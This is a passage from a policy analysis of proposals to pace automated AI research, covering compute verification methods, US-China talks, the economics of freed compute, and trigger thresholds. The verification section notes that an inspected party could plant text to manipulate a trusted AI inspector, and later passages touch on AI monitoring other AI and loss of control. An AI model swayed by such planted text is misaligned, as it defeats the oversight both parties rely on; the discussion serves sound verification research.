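Inside the United States, auditors with access to a company's records could check compliance with most of the proposed limits, and the government could prosecute anyone who lied to them. Neither the United States nor China is likely to give the other's auditors that much access. The Institute for Progress describes several verification methods that would reveal less.

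Metering is the simplest way to check what a data centre is doing. Devices attached to its existing equipment record measurements such as power use and classify the work from them. Pretraining keeps many chips busy at the same time, which produces large, coordinated peaks in power use, while serving customers uses less power, more evenly. Early evidence suggests that the two are easy to tell apart when nobody is hiding anything, but it is not yet known whether metering still works when a company disguises its training.

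Even a power meter that no one had tampered with would miss most of the relevant research. Pretraining's share of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic is projected to fall from 67 percent in early 2024 to 7 percent by late 2026, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Qian cites. Later stages of training involve a lot of text generation, which probably looks more like ordinary use in the meter's readings. A research agent is a model doing inference, so a power meter can hardly distinguish it from a customer's coding assistant.

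Chips could provide more detail through attestation, which means securely reporting something about the code they are running. Nvidia's Confidential Computing already does this in a limited way. A better version might prove that a data centre was running only an approved model without revealing users' data, though it would not show what people did with the model's answers. The AI Futures Project thinks companies would find software-based proofs hard to fake without physically tampering with their data centres, but a government would have far more opportunity to tamper. An international deal would therefore need more robust hardware, which developers have not finished.

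Inspectors could also re-run a small random sample of the work to check the declared results. Like a tax audit, this deters cheating without requiring inspectors to check everything. If 1 percent of the declared jobs were false and inspectors re-ran 300 at random, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. If only 0.1 percent were false, the chance would fall to about 26 percent. Re-running a job confirms what the computer did but not why, and inspectors cannot sample a job that nobody declared.

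An AI inspector is the most promising way to check a limit on automated research, because it could read what the agents were working on and identify the purpose. Both sides would agree on a trusted AI system, which would read sensitive records, report only whether the other side had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. This method is also the easiest to fool, because the inspected side could plant text that manipulates the inspector. The Institute for Progress expects a constant cycle of new tricks and new defenses, and recommends using several methods together and comparing the results.

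None of these methods can find a secret data centre. Governments would instead need spies, intercepted communications, satellite and infrared images, and records of where chips go. The institute compares this to the way US intelligence agencies track nuclear material to support international inspectors. Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and heat, but finding one does not reveal what it is computing. Companies from both countries also use large amounts of compute in third countries, so those countries would have to cooperate too.

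The Institute for Progress says it may be impossible, even in principle, to verify compliance with a rule that allows reinforcement learning only when its aim is to make a model better aligned. Several of the pacing proposals rely on a similar exemption for safety research.

### When weak verification turns pacing into a pause

If governments cannot tell what chips are being used for, they can only check limits that are visible from outside. They can count data centres and see whether they are running, but not whether a data centre is being used to design a new model or to answer questions from hospital staff. An agreement that both sides could trust would then have to shut down both kinds of work. For this reason, the Institute for Progress warns that pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing". The AI Futures Project thinks that, without preparation, each country might have to switch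 off most of its AI chips.

It hopes instead for hardware changes that would restrict data centres to inference. Customers could then keep using finished models, but the restriction would not stop research agents, which also run on inference. A full halt would not remove the problem either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours an eventual halt, but its open questions include how to monitor the compute that governments know about.

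The Institute for Progress estimates that, even by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. No organisation is responsible for having the tools ready when governments need them, so the institute proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry and funded partly by philanthropists.

The consortium would decide what governments need to verify and by when. It would pay research teams and give them hardware to test their ideas. A good test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars. The consortium would also hold a contest in which each team runs a small data centre under a mock agreement, such as "only inference is allowed". Teams would win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. The consortium would also coordinate work to build a pilot data centre that outsiders could fully verify.

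The institute admits that a contest cannot match what a government's best hackers would do to evade a real treaty. Foreign governments might also distrust tools that the US government helped develop. Involving other countries from the start would be best, but the institute thinks speed is probably more important.

### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to a forum where they could discuss such tools. After President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits and a separate channel for AI incidents. The dialogue was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

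The announcement contained no limit on AI research. InfoCom notes that it set no starting date for the incident channel and did not specify which incidents the channel would cover or what information the two sides would share. The name was also unsettled. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like "super intelligence", while China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

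US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that a Chinese spokesman welcomed the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI.

Agreeing to pace research would be much harder. After Amodei's September essay, the state newspaper China Daily called his suggestion a "self-serving bid for profit". In the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium says Beijing takes AI risks seriously but rejects the idea that China's own progress is the problem. China also argues that banning distillation is an unfair trade practice, so the US effort to protect its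 lead is another source of conflict. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about releasing models openly. But judging by its response to COVID-19, she expects Beijing to close itself off instead of sharing what happened, which would defeat the purpose of an incident channel.

The Institute for Progress recommends first using the dialogue to prepare. The two countries could develop common guidelines for automated research and discuss which verification tools they would accept and whether each side or a third party would do the checking. Companies from both countries signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, so common guidelines have a precedent.

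## Whether freed compute and staff would spread existing AI faster

Supporters of targeted pacing expect AI companies to use the chips and staff freed from internal research to serve more customers, lower prices and build new applications. The public would then get more from existing AI while the frontier advanced more slowly. The Institute for Progress says such a shift "might unlock the benefits of AI more broadly", and its criteria for any policy include slowing diffusion as little as possible. 80,000 Hours thinks people have "barely scratched the surface" of what today's models could do. The effect of the freed resources would depend on what stops people from using more AI now.

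AI companies have too few chips for their customers, so they charge high prices or limit use, which slows the spread of existing AI. Moving chips out of research would ease the shortage. But a firm adopting AI also has to reorganise its work, train its employees, learn when to trust a model and satisfy its regulators. More chips would not help with these tasks, though staff moved out of research might help a little.

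### Shortages that more chips would ease

Customers were short of compute for most of 2026. In April, Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* reported that OpenAI had scrapped its video app Sora partly to free chips, and that Anthropic was rationing use at peak hours. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reported that Anthropic's service for developers worked 98.95 percent of the time over 90 days. It was therefore down for about 23 hours, while the usual cloud standard of 99.99 percent would allow 13 minutes. The founder of the software company Retool preferred Anthropic's model but switched to OpenAI because of the outages. Curry (2026), in *Google Limits Meta’s Gemini Access as AI Demand Surges*, describes reports that Google could not give Meta all the capacity it wanted, which delayed some of Meta's projects.

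During a shortage, extra chips can quickly turn into extra use. In May, Anthropic leased SpaceX's entire Colossus 1 data centre, with more than 220,000 chips, mainly to serve paying customers. It promised much higher limits for its coding tool, an end to peak-hour throttling for subscribers, and a higher cap on developers' requests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*. These chips came from outside the company, but customers would notice no difference if they had come from its research.

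The shortage had eased somewhat by December. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that SpaceX cut its rents for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by 20 to 35 percent, and that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 older chips. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* reports that some AI companies that rented too much compute are now trying to resell it. But rents for one common Blackwell chip were still 48 percent higher than in late August. Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, also reports Musk saying that Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts of capacity, although he has an interest in saying so because SpaceX rents compute to Anthropic.

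JPMorgan expects shipments of new AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, which would ease the shortage without any pacing. A cap that started in 2027 might therefore free chips when customers needed them less. But Tunguz reports in *There's not enough AI* that Amazon's chief executive told investors he expected the company to be short of capacity in 2027 too.

### Firms that could buy more AI but don't

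Data on business spending suggest that chips are not the main obstacle to adopting AI for most firms. Ramp, a corporate card company, has data on payments by more than 70,000 US businesses, which may not be typical. According to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026), 55.9 percent of them paid for AI in September. The rest did not, although anyone could buy a basic subscription. The share of firms paying had barely grown in a month, and Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian thought adoption might be near its peak.

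The 1 percent of companies that spend the most on AI spent $9,568 per employee in September. UA.News' *AI token spending rose 1.5% in August–September* puts the median company at $12 to $15 per employee per month. If prices halved, the median company would save about $7 per employee a month, which is hardly enough to make it reorganise its work. Lower prices matter much more to the heaviest users, but most of them would use AI anyway.

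Many firms may also not need much more AI. Kharazian points out that technology and financial firms want agents for programming, while a medical office or a car dealership may never need to spend as much. He says in ot.gr's *AI* (2026) that the companies that use AI most are slowing their spending fastest, and that a fairly cheap model can now do a lot of work.

Agents could in principle work nights and weekends, raising a firm's use of AI without taking more of its employees' time. Ramp looked for signs of this and found none. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly AI use fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments. Employees still seem to start and supervise most of the work. If so, the number of people who know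 how to use agents limits how much compute a firm can use.

### Slow diffusion as the normal case

This may be typical. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform the economy and society "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*).

*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan based on the essay, separates several stages that people often call AI progress. Invention produces new methods and capabilities, such as language models. Innovation turns them into products, such as a code editor with built-in AI. Diffusion begins when early users try the products, for example to make simple apps for themselves, and continues as people and organisations adapt to them. Each stage has its own delays. A model can do very well on a test before anyone has built a useful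 product from it, and a useful product can sit unused in a firm that has not changed how it works. Similarly, electric motors brought large gains to factories only after owners redesigned whole buildings around them.

Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote a guide to the essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. In it, they address common misunderstandings and compare their view with the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario. They are turning the argument into a book, planned for 2027.

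If they are right, the public would lose less from pacing than its critics fear, because firms have years of work to do with the models they already have. But moving chips would not speed up that work much. Supporters of pacing who say existing AI is far from fully used rely on the first point and sometimes overlook the second.

The account may fit agents less well than it fits earlier software, because an agent might do some of the adapting itself by learning a firm's procedures or connecting its databases. Ramp's weekend figures suggest this is not happening on a large scale yet. Better agents might change that, but a compute cap would slow the research needed to develop them.

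### When customers get 51 percent of the chips

In Larsen and Dean's example of a compute cap, customers' share of a company's compute rises from 19 to 51 percent, a factor of about 2.7. If the company's total compute and efficiency stay the same, its existing capacity is full, and it sells everything it can produce, the effect on price and revenue depends on the price elasticity of demand, *ε*, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If *ε* is constant, the new price is 2.7^(−1/*ε*) times the old one, and the new revenue is 2.7^(1−1/*ε*) times the old revenue.

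| Elasticity of demand | Change in price | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (elastic) | −39% | +64% |
| 1.1 | −59% | +9% |
| 1 | −63% | none |
| 0.5 (inelastic) | −86% | −63% |

Customers use 2.7 times as much AI in every row, but the company gains only if demand is elastic. Its chips cost the same as before, so most of any change in revenue shows up in profit. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. With an elasticity of 0.5, a company in that position would keep 37 percent of its old revenue, which would not cover the chips.

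If demand is inelastic, no company would choose to sell the freed compute to customers, because it would do better to leave chips idle or end some of its leases. A cap on research allows this, so it does not guarantee that customers get any of the freed compute. The AI Futures Project's earlier proposal, a minimum share of compute for customers, is stricter, but a company could still comply by shrinking its total compute. The chips it gave up might go to another AI company or to a business unrelated to language models.

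The available estimates put the price elasticity of demand close to 1. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, which uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and from Microsoft's cloud, finds short-run elasticities just above 1. The blogger whoisnnamdi, in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, gets almost exactly 1. In Ramp data reported by Freedom Bunker, businesses' spending rose by 1.65 percent from September to October. The data also show a 21 percent fall in the average price per token. If the price fell over the same month, use rose by about 29 percent, which implies an elasticity of roughly 1.1. But other things also changed, including model quality.

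Under a cap, demand could be more or less elastic than these figures indicate. Some of the measured response may come from customers switching between models. If every company got more capacity at once, they could not all gain customers from each other, so total demand might be less elastic. Over several years it could be more elastic, since cheap AI gives firms a reason to build products that would be unprofitable at today's prices. The Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile* (2026) reports that token prices had fallen by more than 90 percent since 2023, yet total spending had roughly doubled in a year. But better models probably caused much of that growth, and a cap would slow their arrival.

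The table also assumes that everyone willing to pay the current price is already served. During a shortage, the company can sell some of the new capacity without cutting its price. If customers want 50 percent more than the company can supply at the current price, for example, it can increase sales by half before the price has to fall. With an elasticity of 1, selling all the new capacity then lowers the price by 44 percent instead of 63 percent, and revenue rises by 50 percent instead of staying the same. Keeping the promise of more diffusion therefore costs the company least when chips are scarce.

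Customers of all the leading companies would not necessarily get 2.7 times as much compute. Many people use Claude or the models behind ChatGPT through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the developer may not control those chips, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains. A cap on the developer's own compute would not change that part of the supply. Epoch AI also thinks most of the world's AI compute is outside the frontier companies. Reallocation could therefore greatly increase the supply of the best models but have much less effect on the supply of AI in general.

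### What pacing would cost the companies

Anthropic's prospectus gives real numbers to compare with the example. In the first half of 2026, the company spent at most 27 percent of its compute budget on serving customers and at least 66 percent on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. It also said demand had consistently exceeded its available compute.

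Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in those six months. It would have earned about $14.5 billion more if it had raised the share of its compute serving customers from 27 to 51 percent and sold all of it at the same prices. If the price elasticity of demand had been 1 and there had been no unmet demand, it would have earned nothing extra. The extra would probably have been somewhere in between. Anthropic had customers waiting and a high margin on each sale, but it kept most of its compute in research, so it evidently expects the research to be worth more than the sales it gives up.

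Much of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that self-improving AI is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic will lose to its competitors without it. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI says its September pause hurt it competitively, and it wants common standards so that careful companies do not fall behind. A cap on every frontier company would remove most of this disadvantage, because none would lose customers to a rival that kept going. The companies could still lose ground to foreign developers. ChinaTalk expects US companies to lose revenue, but not necessarily to Chinese ones.

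Contracts that the companies have already signed add a further cost. Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an estimated $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* reports that revenue grew from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, and raises the possibility that the slower recent growth means demand is close to saturation. If a cap delayed better models, Anthropic would have to pay for these chips by selling much more use of its existing models.

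A cap might even help a money-losing company in the short run. OpenAI's operating loss was about $13.5 billion last quarter, according to the Financial Times figures in Freedom Bunker, and Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If an industry-wide cap let OpenAI rent fewer research chips without falling behind, its losses would shrink. Investors might be unhappy, since they value the company for what its future models could earn.

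### Moving the people

Unlike chips, researchers can resign, so a company that capped its research alone could lose some of its best people to rivals, as one case at Google suggests. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a pioneer of modern AI. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that less than two years later he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and that he left for OpenAI soon afterwards. He may have had other reasons to leave. A cap on all the leading companies would give researchers fewer places to go, though a start-up below the cap's threshold or a foreign company might still attract them.

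How useful a researcher's skills are elsewhere depends on the job. An engineer who makes training run efficiently on thousands of chips could probably learn quite quickly to make models cheaper to serve. An expert in pretraining data would be less useful to a hospital than someone who knows how the hospital keeps its records. Safety and security work is closer to what many researchers already do, and both OpenAI and Anthropic moved people into it this year. There is less evidence of researchers moving into applications.

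The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, while millions of firms would have to change how they work. Freed staff could help a few large customers directly, but the customers' own employees would have to do most of the adapting. A small team can have a large effect if it builds something that many people can use without reorganising much, as AlphaFold's developers did for biologists. Building such tools seems a better use of scarce researchers than consulting.

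### Later research, cheaper models and misuse

Critics of pacing can object that more sales now would pay for more research later. Under a cap on research's share of compute, some of that growth could happen even before the cap ends. If the extra revenue let a company buy 20 percent more chips, its permitted research compute would also grow by 20 percent. An absolute limit on research compute would prevent this, although the company could still save the money until the limit ended. The elasticity estimates weaken the objection, because companies may not earn much extra revenue.

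A more serious objection is that frontier research makes existing abilities cheaper. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model costs about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency, while keeping its margins. If the cost of serving fell by as much as the price, the same chips could do 1.67 times as many tasks. Two such improvements would multiply the number of tasks by about 2.8, slightly more than the whole shift from 19 to 51 percent. A cap that delayed these improvements by a year or two could leave customers worse off than no cap would.

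Supporters could reply that other savings would remain, such as those from better hardware and competition from open models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* finds that open models are about 90 percent cheaper than closed models of the same ability. Regulators could also exempt work that only makes finished models cheaper to run. But cheaper inference also lets research agents run more experiments, so an exemption would weaken the cap. A waiting period has less of this problem, since companies could keep improving efficiency with older models and release the results to customers immediately.

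Wider use also creates more opportunities for misuse. When prices fall, criminals can afford more attempts at an attack, and foreign developers can collect more answers for distillation. Larsen and Dean's example accounts for some of this by raising compute for misuse checks from 4 to 11 percent of the total, so each chip serving customers still has about a fifth of a chip checking their requests. Companies also already sell these models, so people can study how criminals use them. Defenders get cheaper access as well.

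That reply is weaker for models whose safeguards do not work well enough yet, such as those Anthropic has held back from general release. The company would have to improve its misuse detection before it could use extra chips to offer these models to more customers.

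## Which thresholds opposing camps could accept

People who disagree about how fast AI will improve could agree in advance on an event that would justify slowing it down. The Institute for Progress hopes that concrete thresholds would make this compromise possible. Whether they would depends on why people disagree. Some predict different outcomes, some want different outcomes, and some don't trust anyone to apply the rule.

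### What the camps want

Sceptics of rapid self-improvement, such as Ramez Naam, expect AI to help with research without setting off an intelligence explosion. The Institute for Progress describes two ways this could happen. Data could become a bottleneck, or models could keep improving at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics, without getting much better at messier work. Sceptics can still accept limits. According to Leicht, David Sacks doubts recursive self-improvement but would like companies to spend more compute on good products and less on a process that might become uncontrollable.

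Opponents of new limits object more to government rules than to any forecast. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that President Trump opposes pacing and any binding AI regulation. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast episode from September, says Trump called the whole thing a conspiracy. It also discusses whether product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, could replace such rules. ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) that a compute tax would make AI more expensive to use, especially for small firms, and push investment abroad.

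Trump's view matters because he can veto a bill. Wiblin says Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. If they all voted for a pacing bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Voters seem less of an obstacle. Four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want to keep AI safety rules even if these slow development, though this question is vaguer than asking whether to cap research compute.

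Some people who want faster technological progress would accept conditional limits. In his introduction to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Noah Smith writes that he loves AI but sees a substantial chance that it will design viruses that kill most people within a decade or two. He published the Institute for Progress's argument without taking a side on pacing. Leicht (2026) called a pause "bad policy and worse politics" in March, but in November he argued that pacing could be good policy even for a techno-optimist. Such a person most fears a crackdown close to nationalisation, which becomes more likely if AI moves so fast that politicians panic.

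Some company leaders, including Amodei, want a speed limit. Sam Altman and Elon Musk joined his call on the day of his September essay, according to Holland & Knight. They generally want rivals to slow down too. An earlier Anthropic pledge applied only if every rival did the same, and Tech Trenches describes it as one "that never has to be kept". Mark Zuckerberg, who attacked his rivals' talk of doom, has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to inference. Leicht notes that a cynic could say this is because Meta is better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs.

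Those who want a halt disagree about what to stop and for how long. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday propose stopping for perhaps ten years. Under their plan, chipmakers would produce only chips that can run existing models but cannot practically train new ones, so the public could keep using today's AI. Olle Häggström wants a company to hold back even if its competitors do not.

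The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, but part of its plan depends on what others do. The pause is meant partly to show China that the United States is serious, and negotiations for an international slowdown would follow. Lifland names two possible deals, the group's own Plan A and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Plan S. If China seemed determined to race whatever the United States offered, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

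In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith takes a position between the two camps. A philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, he wants society to be able to slow AI down if the evidence calls for it, which he calls "building the brakes". He thinks opponents of restraint often avoid the hardest case, where people will survive only by slowing down. In that case, he argues, ruling out a slowdown means planning for everyone to die. But he also warns that restraint can concentrate power or give an advantage to authoritarian governments, and that these harms could outweigh the benefits even while some risk of losing control of AI remains.

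### The bargain in numbers

A compromise may be possible if the camps differ mainly in what they predict, because each could then accept a rule that takes effect only when a measured event happens. Sceptics would lose little by agreeing, since they expect the rule never to take effect, and worried people expect it to take effect when they need it.

The numbers in this example are invented to show what the argument depends on. Suppose a limit on research causes society a loss of 100 units while it is in force. A limit that starts in time prevents a loss of 200 units if automated research takes off, and prevents nothing if it never does. Preparing for a conditional limit causes a loss of 2 units in either case. The sceptic puts the chance of a take-off at 5 percent, and the worried person puts it at 60 percent.

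| Rule | Expected net benefit to the sceptic | Expected net benefit to the worried person |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 0 |
| Limit now | −90 | +20 |
| Limit only after a take-off | +3 | +58 |

The sceptic and the worried person can both accept the conditional limit, even though their forecasts differ. For the sceptic, an immediate limit costs 100 units and prevents an expected 10 units of harm. The conditional limit prevents the same expected harm at an expected cost of 7 units, including preparation. The worried person also does better with the conditional limit, because she avoids the cost of a limit in the 40 percent of cases where nothing happens.

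Carlsmith poses a similar test as two questions. He asks people who dismiss the risk of losing control of AI what would change their minds, and what they would think of restraint if that happened. A trigger is a written answer to the first question that both sides agree on before anyone knows which side is right.

These numbers assume the limit starts in time to prevent 200 units of harm. If it starts late and prevents fewer than 140, the sceptic is better off with no rule. Below about 137, the worried person would rather have a limit now. In this example, both would stop favouring the bargain at almost the same point, when delay removes about 30 percent of the benefit.

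### False alarms and late ones

A trigger can also fire when there is no danger. If the sceptic sees a 20 percent chance of such a false alarm, on top of the 5 percent chance of a real take-off, his expected cost rises to 27 units and he loses 17 by agreeing. The worried person would still gain 38. The sceptic therefore has more reason to insist on an accurate trigger, and in this example he can accept at most a 3 percent chance of a false alarm. That standard is hard to meet with a measurement like METR's, where the true speed-up could plausibly have been 1.3 or 3.

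Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* finds no single best trigger for responding to an intelligence explosion and suggests combining several. These include how much more productive AI makes researchers, how much of a company's compute goes to running AI for its own research, and how fast benchmark scores rise.

Suppose each of these three measures has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of catching a real take-off. A rule that requires at least two of them to trigger would have a 2.8 percent chance of a false alarm and about a 90 percent chance of catching a real take-off. These figures hold only if the measures err independently. In practice, all three could come from the same company's records, and a new kind of model could distort them all at once.

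A limit could also expire after a few weeks unless officials confirmed the danger. A false alarm might then cause a loss of 10 units instead of 100, and the sceptic could accept a 30 percent chance of one. An expiry date gives up some protection, because a company that wanted to continue would only have to delay the officials' decision until the limit ran out.

A speed threshold can also fail in the opposite way, when danger arrives before the trigger fires. The Hugging Face breach didn't depend on how fast research was moving, and a model could help someone make a biological weapon while progress stayed on its old trend. Even when the trigger measures the right thing, the response may be too slow. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubled every four months and Congress needed a year to act, models would be able to do tasks eight times as long by the time the limit took effect. Leicht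 makes the same complaint about laws that take longer to pass than companies need to build a new generation of models.

Calero proposes a circuit-breaker, a limit that starts automatically when a measurement passes a set value. Governments could also plan in advance how the limit would tighten or loosen, and the plan would apply unless somebody overrode it. Automatic limits avoid the delay of waiting for officials to act, but they make false alarms harder to prevent, so they need quick review more than limits that officials impose.

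The trigger may also have fired before talks begin. People already dispute whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold, and Freedom Bunker quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as seeing "all these early signs of recursive self-improvement" in September. A sceptic may have given a proposed trigger a 5 percent chance of firing, but once he knows it has fired, agreeing to the rule means agreeing to an immediate limit, which he rejected at the start. Negotiators could raise the threshold to three or five times the earlier pace, but the worried camp would reasonably expect them to raise it again when companies came close to it.

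### Trust, power and values

Someone has to measure whether a threshold has been crossed, and each camp distrusts a different candidate for the job. On ChinaTalk's podcast, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. The episode also covers METR's "monopoly on trust" and whether AI researchers could serve on something like a jury.

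The AI Futures Project lists other possible auditors, including a government agency, representatives of rival companies, whistleblowers, and government-approved private assessors like the firms that certify ships. Rivals would know where to look, but they would also learn each other's secrets and gain whenever a competitor had to stop. Several private assessors seem easier for the camps to accept than a single agency, particularly if the law set out in advance how to combine their results. Companies could still pressure all the assessors in the same direction.

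A rule may also expand after the camps agree to it. Calero describes a fear that a government with the power to slow AI would use it even when it was the wrong tool. Brivael Le Pogam also worries mainly about the officials who would hold this power, though he expects the leading companies to write the rules as well. A sceptic who shares these worries cannot judge the bargain by the 5 percent chance in the original rule, because he expects the limit to change after he agrees to it. Congress could write the threshold, the maximum length of the limit and an end date into the law, so that extending the limit would take another vote, though some people in the halt camp would see that as a flaw.

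The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* treats a coordinated slowdown that starts at agreed risk thresholds as the most serious version of the case for a pause, but questions whether the world still has the political capacity to stop. If it does not, sceptics would give up almost nothing by accepting such a rule, because it would not protect anyone.

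Measurement cannot settle a disagreement about what people want. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz discusses the plan to let AI systems eventually take charge of the world. He thinks every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI. This would also require a cap on the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak does not know a good way to set one. Someone who thinks people should never hand over control would reject a threshold that allowed superintelligence once it was safe, however accurate the tests were. Casar's permanent ban also rules out such a threshold.

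An opponent's values could also lead him to reject the bargain. Suppose he cares so much about the cures a slowdown would delay that he values the limit's benefit at 50 units instead of 200. He then loses by agreeing, even if research takes off. But at a 5 percent chance of takeoff, his expected loss is only 4.5 units, including the burden of preparation. The political argument from Leicht and the Institute for Progress could still give him a reason to agree. If a plan made a crackdown that would set him back 500 units just one percentage point less likely, it would be worth 5 units to him.

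### Rivals who would have to agree

A company or country may accept a threshold in principle and still refuse to act on it while its rivals continue. People often compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks the situation may be easier to resolve than that. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly.

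Suppose a future led by one's own country is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and a future the two countries share is worth something in between. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 0.5, because it leads to extinction half the time. Holding back is worth 0.9 times the value of the shared future, so it is better if the shared future is worth more than about 0.56. But if the rival races, racing carries a lower risk of extinction than holding back and gives survivors a better future. If the shared future is worth more than 0.56, each country therefore wants to do what the other does. Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only together but will chase hares if they expect the others to leave.

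This partly explains why company leaders ask for limits that bind everyone. In a stag hunt, an offer to slow down if others do can be sincere, though it looks like an excuse. It also helps if leaders don't assume that China will refuse, because that assumption can lead China to refuse. China's public response has so far been hostile, but according to ChinaTalk, the US could slow down somewhat on its own without losing its lead.

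The comparison fails if one side does not believe in the danger. Suppose a government thinks racing alone carries a 5 percent chance of extinction and mutual restraint a 1 percent chance. It would hold back only if it valued a shared future at least 96 percent as much as one it led alone. Carlsmith says such a government may race whatever others do, and may not want an agreement. A trigger both governments trusted could help only if the measured event raised the doubting government's own estimate of the risk.

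### How the designs fare

Leicht distinguishes three types of pacing. Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI development, safety gates require companies to pass a standard before they go further, and speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. He wants governments to prepare all three and use them in sequence. Compute caps are input limits, while safety cases and the perplexity ceiling are mostly safety gates. A waiting period is also an input limit, because it limits the AI that does the research, though Amodei calls it a speed limit.

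Leicht writes that input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but they seem easy to game. He separates all pacing from safety legislation, since someone could oppose detailed safety rules and still want slower progress to give defenders time. Someone else could want strict safety rules without slowing frontier AI. The two groups could support different types of pacing, and a bill that combined them could lose both groups' support.

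Calero sorts proposals by method and by target, which can be the use of finished models, training, research as a whole, or data centres and chips. Governments can apply caps, taxes or other regulation to any of these targets. Caps suit harms that appear suddenly past some level, such as loss of control, because they limit the quantity directly. Taxes suit harms that grow gradually, and they let the most valuable work continue, but officials cannot know in advance how much research a given tax will prevent. Calero's own plan uses both, and would raise the cap on research compute for companies with an approved safety case.

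The table applies the bargain to each design. "Stalls" means automated research never speeds up progress much. The last column is partly inferred from each camp's general arguments, since few people have commented on every design.

| Design | What it measures | Who pays if automation stalls | How easy it is to misread | Who objects most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional speed threshold | Rate of improvement | Taxpayers, for preparation | Very easy, because the result depends on the index and baseline | The halt camp |
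| Compute cap | Share of compute used for capabilities research | Companies, and customers who wait longer for better models | Fairly easy, because companies can relabel work | Sceptics and opponents of new limits |
| Tax on research compute | Research compute above an allowance | Companies that keep expanding research | Fairly easy, for the same reason | Opponents of new limits |
| Waiting period | Age of the models used for research | Companies, but only a little | Fairly easy, because "new model" and "AI research" need definitions | The halt camp |
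| Perplexity ceiling | How well a model predicts unseen text | Companies that reach the ceiling by other means | Very easy, because it misses later training | Progress advocates |
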